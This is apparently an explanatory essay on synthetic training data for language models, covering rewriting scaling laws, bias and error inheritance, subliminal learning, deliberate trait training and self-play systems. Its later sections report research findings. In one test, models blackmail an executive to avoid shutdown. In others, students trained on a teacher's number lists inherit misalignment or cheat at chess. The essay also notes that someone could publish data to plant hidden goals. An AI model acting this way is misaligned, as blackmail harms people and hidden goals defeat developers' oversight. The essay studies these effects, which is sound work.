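The third possible benefit is knowledge that the rewriter adds. A rewriter trained on some biology might add that cold slows the yeast down, a fact missing from the original page. This helps the student (the model that learns from the rewrites), but a forecaster should count it separately, because somebody first had to train the rewriter on text that explained yeast. Yu and Xiong tried to prevent such additions by rewarding their rewriter for staying faithful to the source. They also rewarded it for good writing and for covering what the student had not yet learned. Their students with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters did better than models trained on the same number of distinct human tokens. However,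 the rewriter was a finished chat model, so some of its own knowledge may still have entered the rewrites.

Rewriters also make mistakes, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* includes several examples. A page on children's sore throats said that removing the tonsils may help if the problem keeps coming back. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters turned the page into a table and listed tonsil removal under "Self-Care Steps". A smaller one, asked for a maths problem, multiplied 62 by 5 and got 252. The paper uses these examples to illustrate the rewriting styles and doesn't measure how common such errors are.

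Developers already rewrite text in bulk. FinePhrase, a public dataset made from educational web pages, has about 338 million rewrites in each of four styles (FAQ, table, tutorial and maths problem), or 1.35 billion in all. Rewritten pages also went into Nemotron-CC-Math, a mathematical dataset of 133 billion tokens. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other uses of generated text. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style text written by other models. Phi-4's developers said this improved reasoning but can weaken a model's grasp of facts. Meta has described a separate stage of training on generated reasoning data, between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

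### A formula for the loss and one for the cost

How much of the training text should be rewritten? *Rewriting Scaling Laws* answers with an extension of the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the same as Chinchilla's. R is now the share of the D training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available.

E(R) replaces Chinchilla's constant floor with one that depends on the mixture:

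E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The formula divides the test text into a part that human documents cover better, of size λₙ, and a part that rewrites cover better, of size λₛ. ρₙ measures how thinly rewrites cover the first part compared with human documents, and ρₛ measures how thinly human documents cover the second compared with rewrites. The λₙ term represents the harm from removing human text, and it grows as R rises. The λₛ term is large when there are no rewrites and shrinks as developers add them. The best mixture balances these two effects.

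With the constants fitted to educational web pages, a mix with 10% rewrites lowers the floor by 0.076. The best share, about 33%, lowers it by 0.083, and using only rewrites lowers it by just 0.015. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first 10%, and a developer who misses the exact optimum loses little.

The last term is the penalty for repeating human text, adapted from the formula by Lovelace and colleagues:

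F = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The number of epochs over the human text is (1 − R)D/T, so the penalty is zero until the second epoch begins. P sets its size, and the factor (1 − R)^s reduces it when rewrites dilute the repeated documents.

Rewriting also uses compute. If the rewriter has N_r parameters, the total is

C = 6ND + 4N_rRD

The first part is ordinary training. The second is rewriting RD tokens, which takes about 2N_r FLOP for each token the rewriter reads and another 2N_r for each token it writes. The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source.

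When human text is plentiful, the best share of rewritten text rises with the compute budget, mainly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the student model grows. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, writing a token takes about twice as much compute as training a 0.55-billion-parameter student on it, but only about 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter student on it.

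### When human text is plentiful

To fit the formula, the team trained about 600 models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, mixed with FinePhrase rewrites. SmolLM2, a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the rewrites. The team left out pages from crawls dated 2023 or later to limit AI-written text. They scored the models on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources that includes Wikipedia, tweets and computer code. Scores were in bits per byte, which measures a model's average prediction error for each byte of text (about one letter in English).

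The best share of rewrites came out below 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the formula forecast 32% at 10^22. The team then trained four models with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget, 33 times the largest one used for the forecast:

| Model | Paloma (bits per byte) | Mathematics (bits per byte) | Code (bits per byte) | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 61.9% |
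| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2 (the rewriter) | 0.972 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 60.6% |

The forecast share did best on Paloma, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the formula, since a 33-fold extrapolation could easily have gone wrong.

A third of the average improvement on Paloma came from just one of its 16 sources, which consists of computer code. FineWeb-Edu contains little code or mathematics, whereas SmolLM2, the rewriter, had trained on special collections of both. Much of this gain therefore came from knowledge that SmolLM2 had learned from those collections and passed to the student through its rewrites. According to the formula, training on rewrites alone is best for code and mathematics once the budget is large enough.

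Elsewhere, human text alone did as well as or better than a mix with rewrites. The best share of rewrites was zero at every budget in the fitted range for Wikipedia and for C4 and RefinedWeb, two collections of ordinary web pages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the model trained on human text scored 73.8% and the model trained on half rewrites scored 72.5%. Human text also did better on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require mathematical theorems, even though rewrites brought large gains on other mathematics.

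The benefit of rewriting also depends on the quality of the human text. When the team switched to DCLM, a stronger collection of web pages, the fitted optimum fell to 8% and the gain in the floor fell from 0.083 to 0.006. If the best human text gains this little, rewriting may be worth less than the headline result suggests to the leading companies, which can afford careful filtering.

### When human text runs short

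The second set of experiments comes closer to the problem that worries forecasters. The team limited itself to 5 billion human tokens and used no stronger model as a rewriter. For each student, it trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over those tokens. Since such a model can't follow instructions, the team fine-tuned it on 4,000 sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much more capable model. These samples totaled 7 million tokens, equal to about 0.14% of the human text.

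Budgets are given in epochs, the number of times a student could have read the human text with the same compute. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best of six tested shares was 13% at a budget of three epochs and 71% at 24 epochs. At the larger budget, the student read about 81 billion tokens. It went through the human documents nearly five times and read each rewrite once, so the rewriter had to produce almost twelve tokens for every distinct human one.

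The student trained for 24 epochs on human text alone overfitted badly and ended at 1.512 bits per byte. Its best score during training, 1.241, is a fairer comparison. Training on rewrites alone reached 1.264, and the best mixture of the two reached about 1.165. Mixtures also beat human text at the three smaller sizes tested.

Here too, human text alone gave the best results in some comparisons. In tests of general questions, it was best for the 3-billion-parameter student up to a budget of six epochs, and for the two middle sizes up to nine. For the smallest, 550-million-parameter student, it was best at seven of the eight budgets.

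Forecasting was also harder in this setting. For the largest student at the largest budget, the formula predicted that a share of 47% would be best, but 71% did best, although the error raised the loss by only about 1%. The budgets exclude the one epoch used to train the rewriter, which would add little to a budget of 24 epochs but a third to a budget of three.

The researchers list other limits. They tried only four styles and one kind of rewriter in each setting, and the best shares apply to FineWeb-Edu. They also assume that writing a token takes as much compute as reading one, which is only roughly true.

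### Why other experiments disagree

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and also found that the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite unfiltered web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English. Models trained on a mix with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on the original pages alone, but models trained only on rewrites were no faster.

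The agreement between 30% and 32% is partly a coincidence, because Kang and colleagues did not count the resources used for rewriting and started with worse web pages. When they asked for questions and answers instead of clear prose, the best share started near 50% for small models and fell towards 30% for larger ones. For textbook chapters written from keywords, the best share was often below 5% at small scale. These results, along with the 8% for DCLM and the 100% for code, suggest that no single share works everywhere.

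A bigger disagreement concerns size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, project that paraphrasing stops helping models with 7 billion parameters or more. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the number of distinct human tokens, D′ the number of paraphrased tokens, and η the value of a paraphrased token relative to a new human one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total value of the paraphrases approaches a ceiling. This ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more human text per parameter. At 20 human tokens per parameter, the paper's constants imply that paraphrases are worth at most as much as about 70% more human text for a model with 600 million parameters, and about 3% more for one with 7 billion.

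Yet the 22-billion-parameter model improved from 1.061 to 0.983 when a third of its text was rewritten. Both teams used SmolLM2 as the rewriter, so the rewriter can't explain the difference. The resources used for rewriting can't explain it either, because Qin and colleagues didn't count them, which should have made paraphrasing look better.

The choice of test text probably explains much of it. Qin and colleagues measured the loss on documents held back from the same collection they trained on. Human text from that collection is the best match for such a test, and a paraphrase always differs slightly from it. Paloma also contains tweets, forum posts and code, which educational web pages cover badly. On Paloma's ordinary web pages, the 22-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from rewrites either.

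Qin and colleagues checked other benchmarks, and the scores tracked the held-out loss in the same way for repeated and paraphrased text. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, so they extrapolated more than tenfold to get the limit at 7 billion. The result for the 22-billion-parameter model was measured, so it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether rewriting can ever help a model that large.

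Other researchers have found a limit to how much generated text is useful. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* describes how Zeyu Qin and colleagues (2025) continued training models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on only generated mathematics, which a model with 123 billion parameters had written from mathematical web pages. Progress levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models reached that plateau with fewer tokens.

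In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a much smaller scale. They took 265 short stories, totalling about 1.6 million tokens, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million generated tokens about them, and asked it questions about the plots. Performance levelled off with all four ways of generating text, and none did as well as letting a model look up passages from the stories while answering.

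But combining two of the methods, question-and-answer pairs and rewritten documents, kept accuracy rising up to 700 million tokens, and it reached 67.0%, slightly better than looking up passages. Part of the reason seems to be that a model learns from the questions how to recall what it has read. Mixing rewritten stories with questions about unrelated medical records even improved the model's answers about the stories. Telling the rewriter to focus on a different question each time also helped, because otherwise it kept returning to the same topics. A plateau in one style of rewriting therefore doesn't prove that a model can learn nothing more from the documents.

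The experiments also seem to conflict on whether a better rewriter helps. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by a model with 70 billion parameters were no better than those by one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse. Han and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model wrote clearly better documents, but not better questions.

The share of generated text may explain this. Kang and colleagues compared rewriters only in mixtures with up to 20% rewrites, while nine-tenths of the text in the story experiment was generated. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* also found that the share mattered. A rewriter with 550 million parameters did slightly better than one with 3 billion when only 13% of a student's text was rewritten, but much worse when all of it was. When the share is small, the human documents can presumably make up for what a weak rewriter leaves out.

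### Can a student surpass its rewriter?

In principle, a student model can become more capable than the model that rewrote its training data. A model can restate a page without already knowing everything on it, much as a copy editor can improve a physicist's article without being able to write one. The student can also be larger than the rewriter, train for longer and train on the original documents.

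The student model with 22 billion parameters and 32% rewrites predicted 10 of Paloma's 16 sources better than SmolLM2, the model that wrote the rewrites, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the student had 13 times as many parameters and still did worse on the overall average. The student trained only on human text also beat SmolLM2 on six of those ten sources. Adding rewrites produced the other four wins, each by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

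The comparison also uses SmolLM2's chat version. Fine-tuning a model to chat tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary web text, and SmolLM2 before that fine-tuning beat the student on 13 of the 16 sources. On general questions, the student answered 62.2% correctly and the chat version 60.6%, but the student trained only on human text already reached 61.9%.

The experiments with 5 billion tokens are more convincing because the rewriter was no larger than the student and was trained on the same human text, so it could add little knowledge. Students trained on mixtures consistently beat their rewriters. That result alone would prove little, since the students used more compute, but the best mixtures also beat human text alone at equal compute. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out. The rewrites added almost no new information about the world, but they seem to have made the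 information already in the documents easier to learn.

Even these rewriters had some outside help, from their fine-tuning. When the team replaced the GLM-5.2 samples with the fine-tuning procedure that had turned SmolLM2 into a chat model, the average loss of the 1-billion-parameter students fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte. Two of the 16 sources, one of them computer code, accounted for 80% of the improvement, and the loss rose on eight of the others. Fine-tuning can apparently let a rewriter pass on a good deal about code, even when the rewriter was pretrained only on the same 5 billion tokens as the student.

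## What generated data passes on from the model that wrote it

In Floridi's terms, text that a language model writes is hybrid data. A model that rewrites source pages can pass on knowledge of computer code that those pages lack. It can also pass on its habits, mistakes and preferences, which developers may not want or even notice.

### Style, variety and bias

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) measured what a single round of fine-tuning passes on. They took about 15,000 questions with answers written by people and had twelve language models answer them too. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more in their wording.

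The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on answers from one model, several models or people. They measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's new answers were by calculating the original model's perplexity on them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered perplexity to 1.26, while fine-tuning on answers from four different models raised it to 1.38 and on human answers to 2.68.

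One round of training on its own output made the model slightly more predictable. Less predictable output isn't always better, since gibberish is hard to predict too, but the version trained on four models' answers also predicted human text better than the original did, so using several source models seems to help. Abdin warns of the same problem in pretraining in *Entropy by Design*, where poorly designed generation makes the text increasingly uniform.

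Social biases can spread in the same way. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on biographies of people in six professions, with up to half written by the model itself. It became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but raised them more for men.

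In most versions of the experiment, the researchers asked for biased biographies, which makes the test harsher than normal practice. But the version without such a request produced the widest gaps in hiring recommendations. In a related experiment on cultural bias, Li and colleagues found that small shares of biased data improved a model's scores on tasks such as detecting hate speech but made it worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia. A developer who checked only the tasks that improved might conclude that the data had helped.

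### Errors that survive filtering

A developer can find and delete a rewriter's arithmetic mistakes, but other errors are harder to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates why some Gemini models doubt that the year is 2026. The team fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 questions from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The fine-tuned model was also confused about the date when another Gemini model had written the answers, but the confusion largely disappeared when models from other companies wrote them.

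Gemini's answers to 734 of the questions mentioned dates. Deleting those questions made almost no difference, but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed the confusion. The team doesn't know exactly why. Deletion leaves the student without an example of the right behaviour, so it may rely on milder hints in the remaining answers.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found something similar with political falsehoods. The teacher, the Chinese model Qwen, often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general questions, removed the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the rest. The student denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China, with answers from a more honest model, cut this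 to about 5%.

The classifier may simply have been too narrow. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that more general political content might carry the falsehoods.

### Subliminal learning

Ordinary answers leave plenty of room for faint traces of a trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues tested data with almost no such room in a study that they released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

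1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

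In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still picked up the misalignment. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that when someone asked the student what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity.

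Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. The numbers are therefore unlikely to contain a readable code, though thousands of lists could still share a statistical pattern that no reader would notice.

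The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. To see why, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b by 0.1, which also raises a + b by 0.1 and slightly changes the numbers it writes.

The student starts with the same parameters and learns to copy the lists. Since a and b affect the numbers equally, training raises each by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's numbers exactly, and its preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's. But in a student with a different internal structure, the numbers might depend on a − b. Copying the same lists would then raise a by 0.05 and lower b by 0.05, so this student's preference for owls would fall.

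The same reasoning works for larger models. Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix showing how the outputs respond to each parameter. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size. Therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the training data is about, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction if that change affected the outputs at all.

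*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this theoretical result covers one step from a shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that the two directions stay aligned over many steps. The result also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, but the teacher in the owl experiment only had an instruction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team argues that an instruction such as "You love cats" works roughly like adding one fixed list to the activations, and that the student learns to add a similar list. Removing this addition eliminated nearly all of the effect.

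### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but only 13% without one, compared with 9% before training.

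*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned part of this conclusion. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model named cats 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained, and 87% of the time when training was limited to the smallest possible add-on. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. The earlier experiments had used too little data to show this.

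Weight decay, which developers can increase to help a model learn more from limited text, also strengthened the effect in student models with large add-ons. Feng and colleagues tested fine-tuning, so this result may not apply to pretraining.

More complex traits can transfer too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained students on a teacher's number lists or on its answers to unrelated questions:

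| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated questions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Replies in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | 23.5% in French | 0% with men's names |
| Cheats in a computer chess game | Number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

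The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished lists. When the team used only the lists, passing on the French habit took 50 times as much data, and the habit peaked at 17%. The letter-counting student trained on ordinary text, but a student from a different model family learned nothing about counting from the same teacher. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much any of this matters in commercial training.

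The errors about dates and Chinese politics passed between models with different starting parameters, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain them. Feng and colleagues did find transfer of animal preferences between different base models, but it was weak.

### Teaching traits on purpose

In one of the fictional dilemmas Anthropic uses to test its models, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Conmy fine-tuned the model Nemotron on answers from Gemma, a Google model that almost always chooses blackmail in this test. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play questions from the training data left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those questions with a better-behaved model's answers cut it to 9%.

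If better answers can weaken an unwanted trait, developers might also use generated text to teach traits they want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Claude wrote the training data:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
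| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as being honest and open about its uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The owl experiment did the same, but here a reader could see the effect in the text. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

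The team also trained a model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't. This kind of training can therefore hide a problem without fixing it. Training on the advice data gave better results in an automated audit, even though that data looked less like the original tests.

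Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so the training had not fully shaped how the models saw themselves. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

### Consequences for forecasting

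As the share of generated data grows, a model's character depends more on earlier models. Live Science quotes Cloud's team warning that misalignment at any point in development could spread to later versions, even if developers remove the obvious signs. The team suggests that safety checks may need to cover where models and their data came from.

Subliminal learning is probably a bigger risk when developers fine-tune copies of one base model than when they pretrain a new model from random parameters. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could publish useful-looking data to plant a hidden goal in other people's models. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

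Inspecting the text alone is not a reliable safeguard. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The same 25,800 number lists had almost no effect in one training setup and a strong effect in another, so a dataset's effect also depends on how developers use it.

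A model can pass on a preference even through human writing if it helps choose that writing. Feng and colleagues used a teacher model, instructed to love owls, to select pairs of human-written answers from existing collections. Student models trained to prefer one answer in each pair became more likely to mention owls. The text is historical data in Floridi's terms, even though its selection reflects a model's preference.

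Floridi was right that the origin of data matters, but his categories are too broad for forecasting. A forecaster would also need to know which model wrote or selected the data, and how that model was trained. Someone who read only the letter-counting student's training text would have had no reason to expect the student to improve at counting. It improved because its teacher's training data included 39,600 counting exercises.

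## Data generated from rules: games, proofs and programs

A program that learns by playing against itself doesn't pick up another model's habits. DeepMind's AlphaZero, Floridi's main example of strictly synthetic data, learned chess this way, without studying human games. Developers have since tried similar methods in geometry, formal proof and programming, where answers can at least be checked against rules.

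### AlphaZero's training loop

For any chess position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of four steps:

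1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to promising positions, and that it hasn't yet tried often. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. Self-play. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
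3. Outcome. The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Update. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises the network for giving low probabilities to moves that the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and devotes half its effort to that move. The update then pushes the 2% towards 50%. If the network estimated the result at 0.1 and the player who sacrificed the bishop wins, the first term is 0.9², or 0.81, so the update raises that estimate too. The next search starts from better estimates and can find even better moves.

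Besides the rules, DeepMind gave AlphaZero a way of representing the board, a maximum game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which determined the amount of random exploration. AlphaZero had no opening book or table of piece values, but it still discovered the 12 most popular human openings.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

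### What AlphaGo took from human games

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo learned Go partly from people. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so a program had to learn from recorded games or self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then had a copy practise against earlier versions of itself until it beat the original in over 80% of games. These practice games were hybrid data, because the player had started as an imitation of humans.

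The AlphaGo team also needed a network to predict who would win from a position. Trained on human games, the network memorised results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the millions of positions contained far fewer independent examples. The team then used AlphaGo to generate 30 million positions, each from a separate game. After training on these, the network had almost equal errors, at 0.226 on positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones.

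AlphaGo's search still worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves. In 2017, however, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had also changed the program's design, so the score doesn't measure the effect of removing human games, but it shows that a program could reach this level without them.

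### Generated theorems and checked proofs

Formal mathematics resembles a board game in that rules determine which steps are legal and when a proof is complete. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, mathematicians write every definition and step precisely enough for a computer to check them against such rules. Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed starting position, so somebody has to decide what to prove.

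AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University presented in *Nature* in January 2024, generated its own theorems. A program drew about a billion random diagrams, and a deduction engine worked out what followed from each. For every conclusion, the program traced which parts of the diagram the proof needed. Some proofs relied on a point or line that the theorem didn't mention. For example, a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles might use the midpoint of its base.

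The AlphaGeometry team generated 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an extra construction, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. When the system's deduction engine got stuck on a new problem, the model generated a construction and the engine tried again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and about 26 for an average gold medallist.

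AlphaGeometry's training data contained no human proofs, although people wrote the deduction rules and the list of possible constructions. This makes it one of the best examples of Floridi's forecast outside board games. But olympiad geometry is a narrow subject, and random diagrams cover much of it. Random statements from the whole of mathematics would be mostly trivial or pointless.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, worked on other areas of mathematics and used more human material. Its network learned first from general code and mathematical text, then from human-written Lean proofs. DeepMind also translated about a million problems written by people into roughly 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a search inspired by AlphaZero's, and learned from the proofs that Lean verified. Even an inaccurate translation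 could be useful, because Lean can still reliably check a proof of the resulting statement.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. Li and colleagues cite this as a silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some.

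These results are now dated. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model as trained on a wide variety of tasks and using neither Lean nor any other tool. The model evidently didn't need a formal checker to write olympiad proofs, though the post doesn't establish what checked the model's answers during training.

### Answers that a computer can mark

Most training against verifiers uses a weaker check than formal proof, such as whether the final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

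DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method widely known. As *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains, the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. It received no reward for the reasoning itself, yet it learned to reflect on its work and check it. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without first training it on worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

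Li and colleagues contrast this with rejection sampling, in which a model trains only on its own answers that pass a check. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

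If all eight attempts fail, every r equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even if the problem is important. AlphaZero rarely faced this difficulty because its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so it won some games even as a beginner. A beginner who attempts a research problem may fail every time.

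*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, May 2025) tried to bring the balance of self-play to programming. One language model both set problems and solved them, and a computer ran the code to check its answers. In some problems, the solver saw a short program and had to work out the output from the input, or the input from the output. In others, it had to reconstruct a program from several examples of its inputs and outputs.

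The model received no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solved. Otherwise, the reward was one minus the success rate, so a problem solved a quarter of the time gave a reward of 0.75. The best version with 7 billion parameters improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests by 10.2 points, to 50.4, and narrowly beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems.

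The "zero" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so the problems it wrote were hybrid data. The reward also measures difficulty but not variety. This is a serious omission because Liu and colleagues saw self-set programming problems become less varied as training continued.

### The mathematics results of 2026

By 2026, language models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics.

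In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of tokens at an existing model's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

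OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

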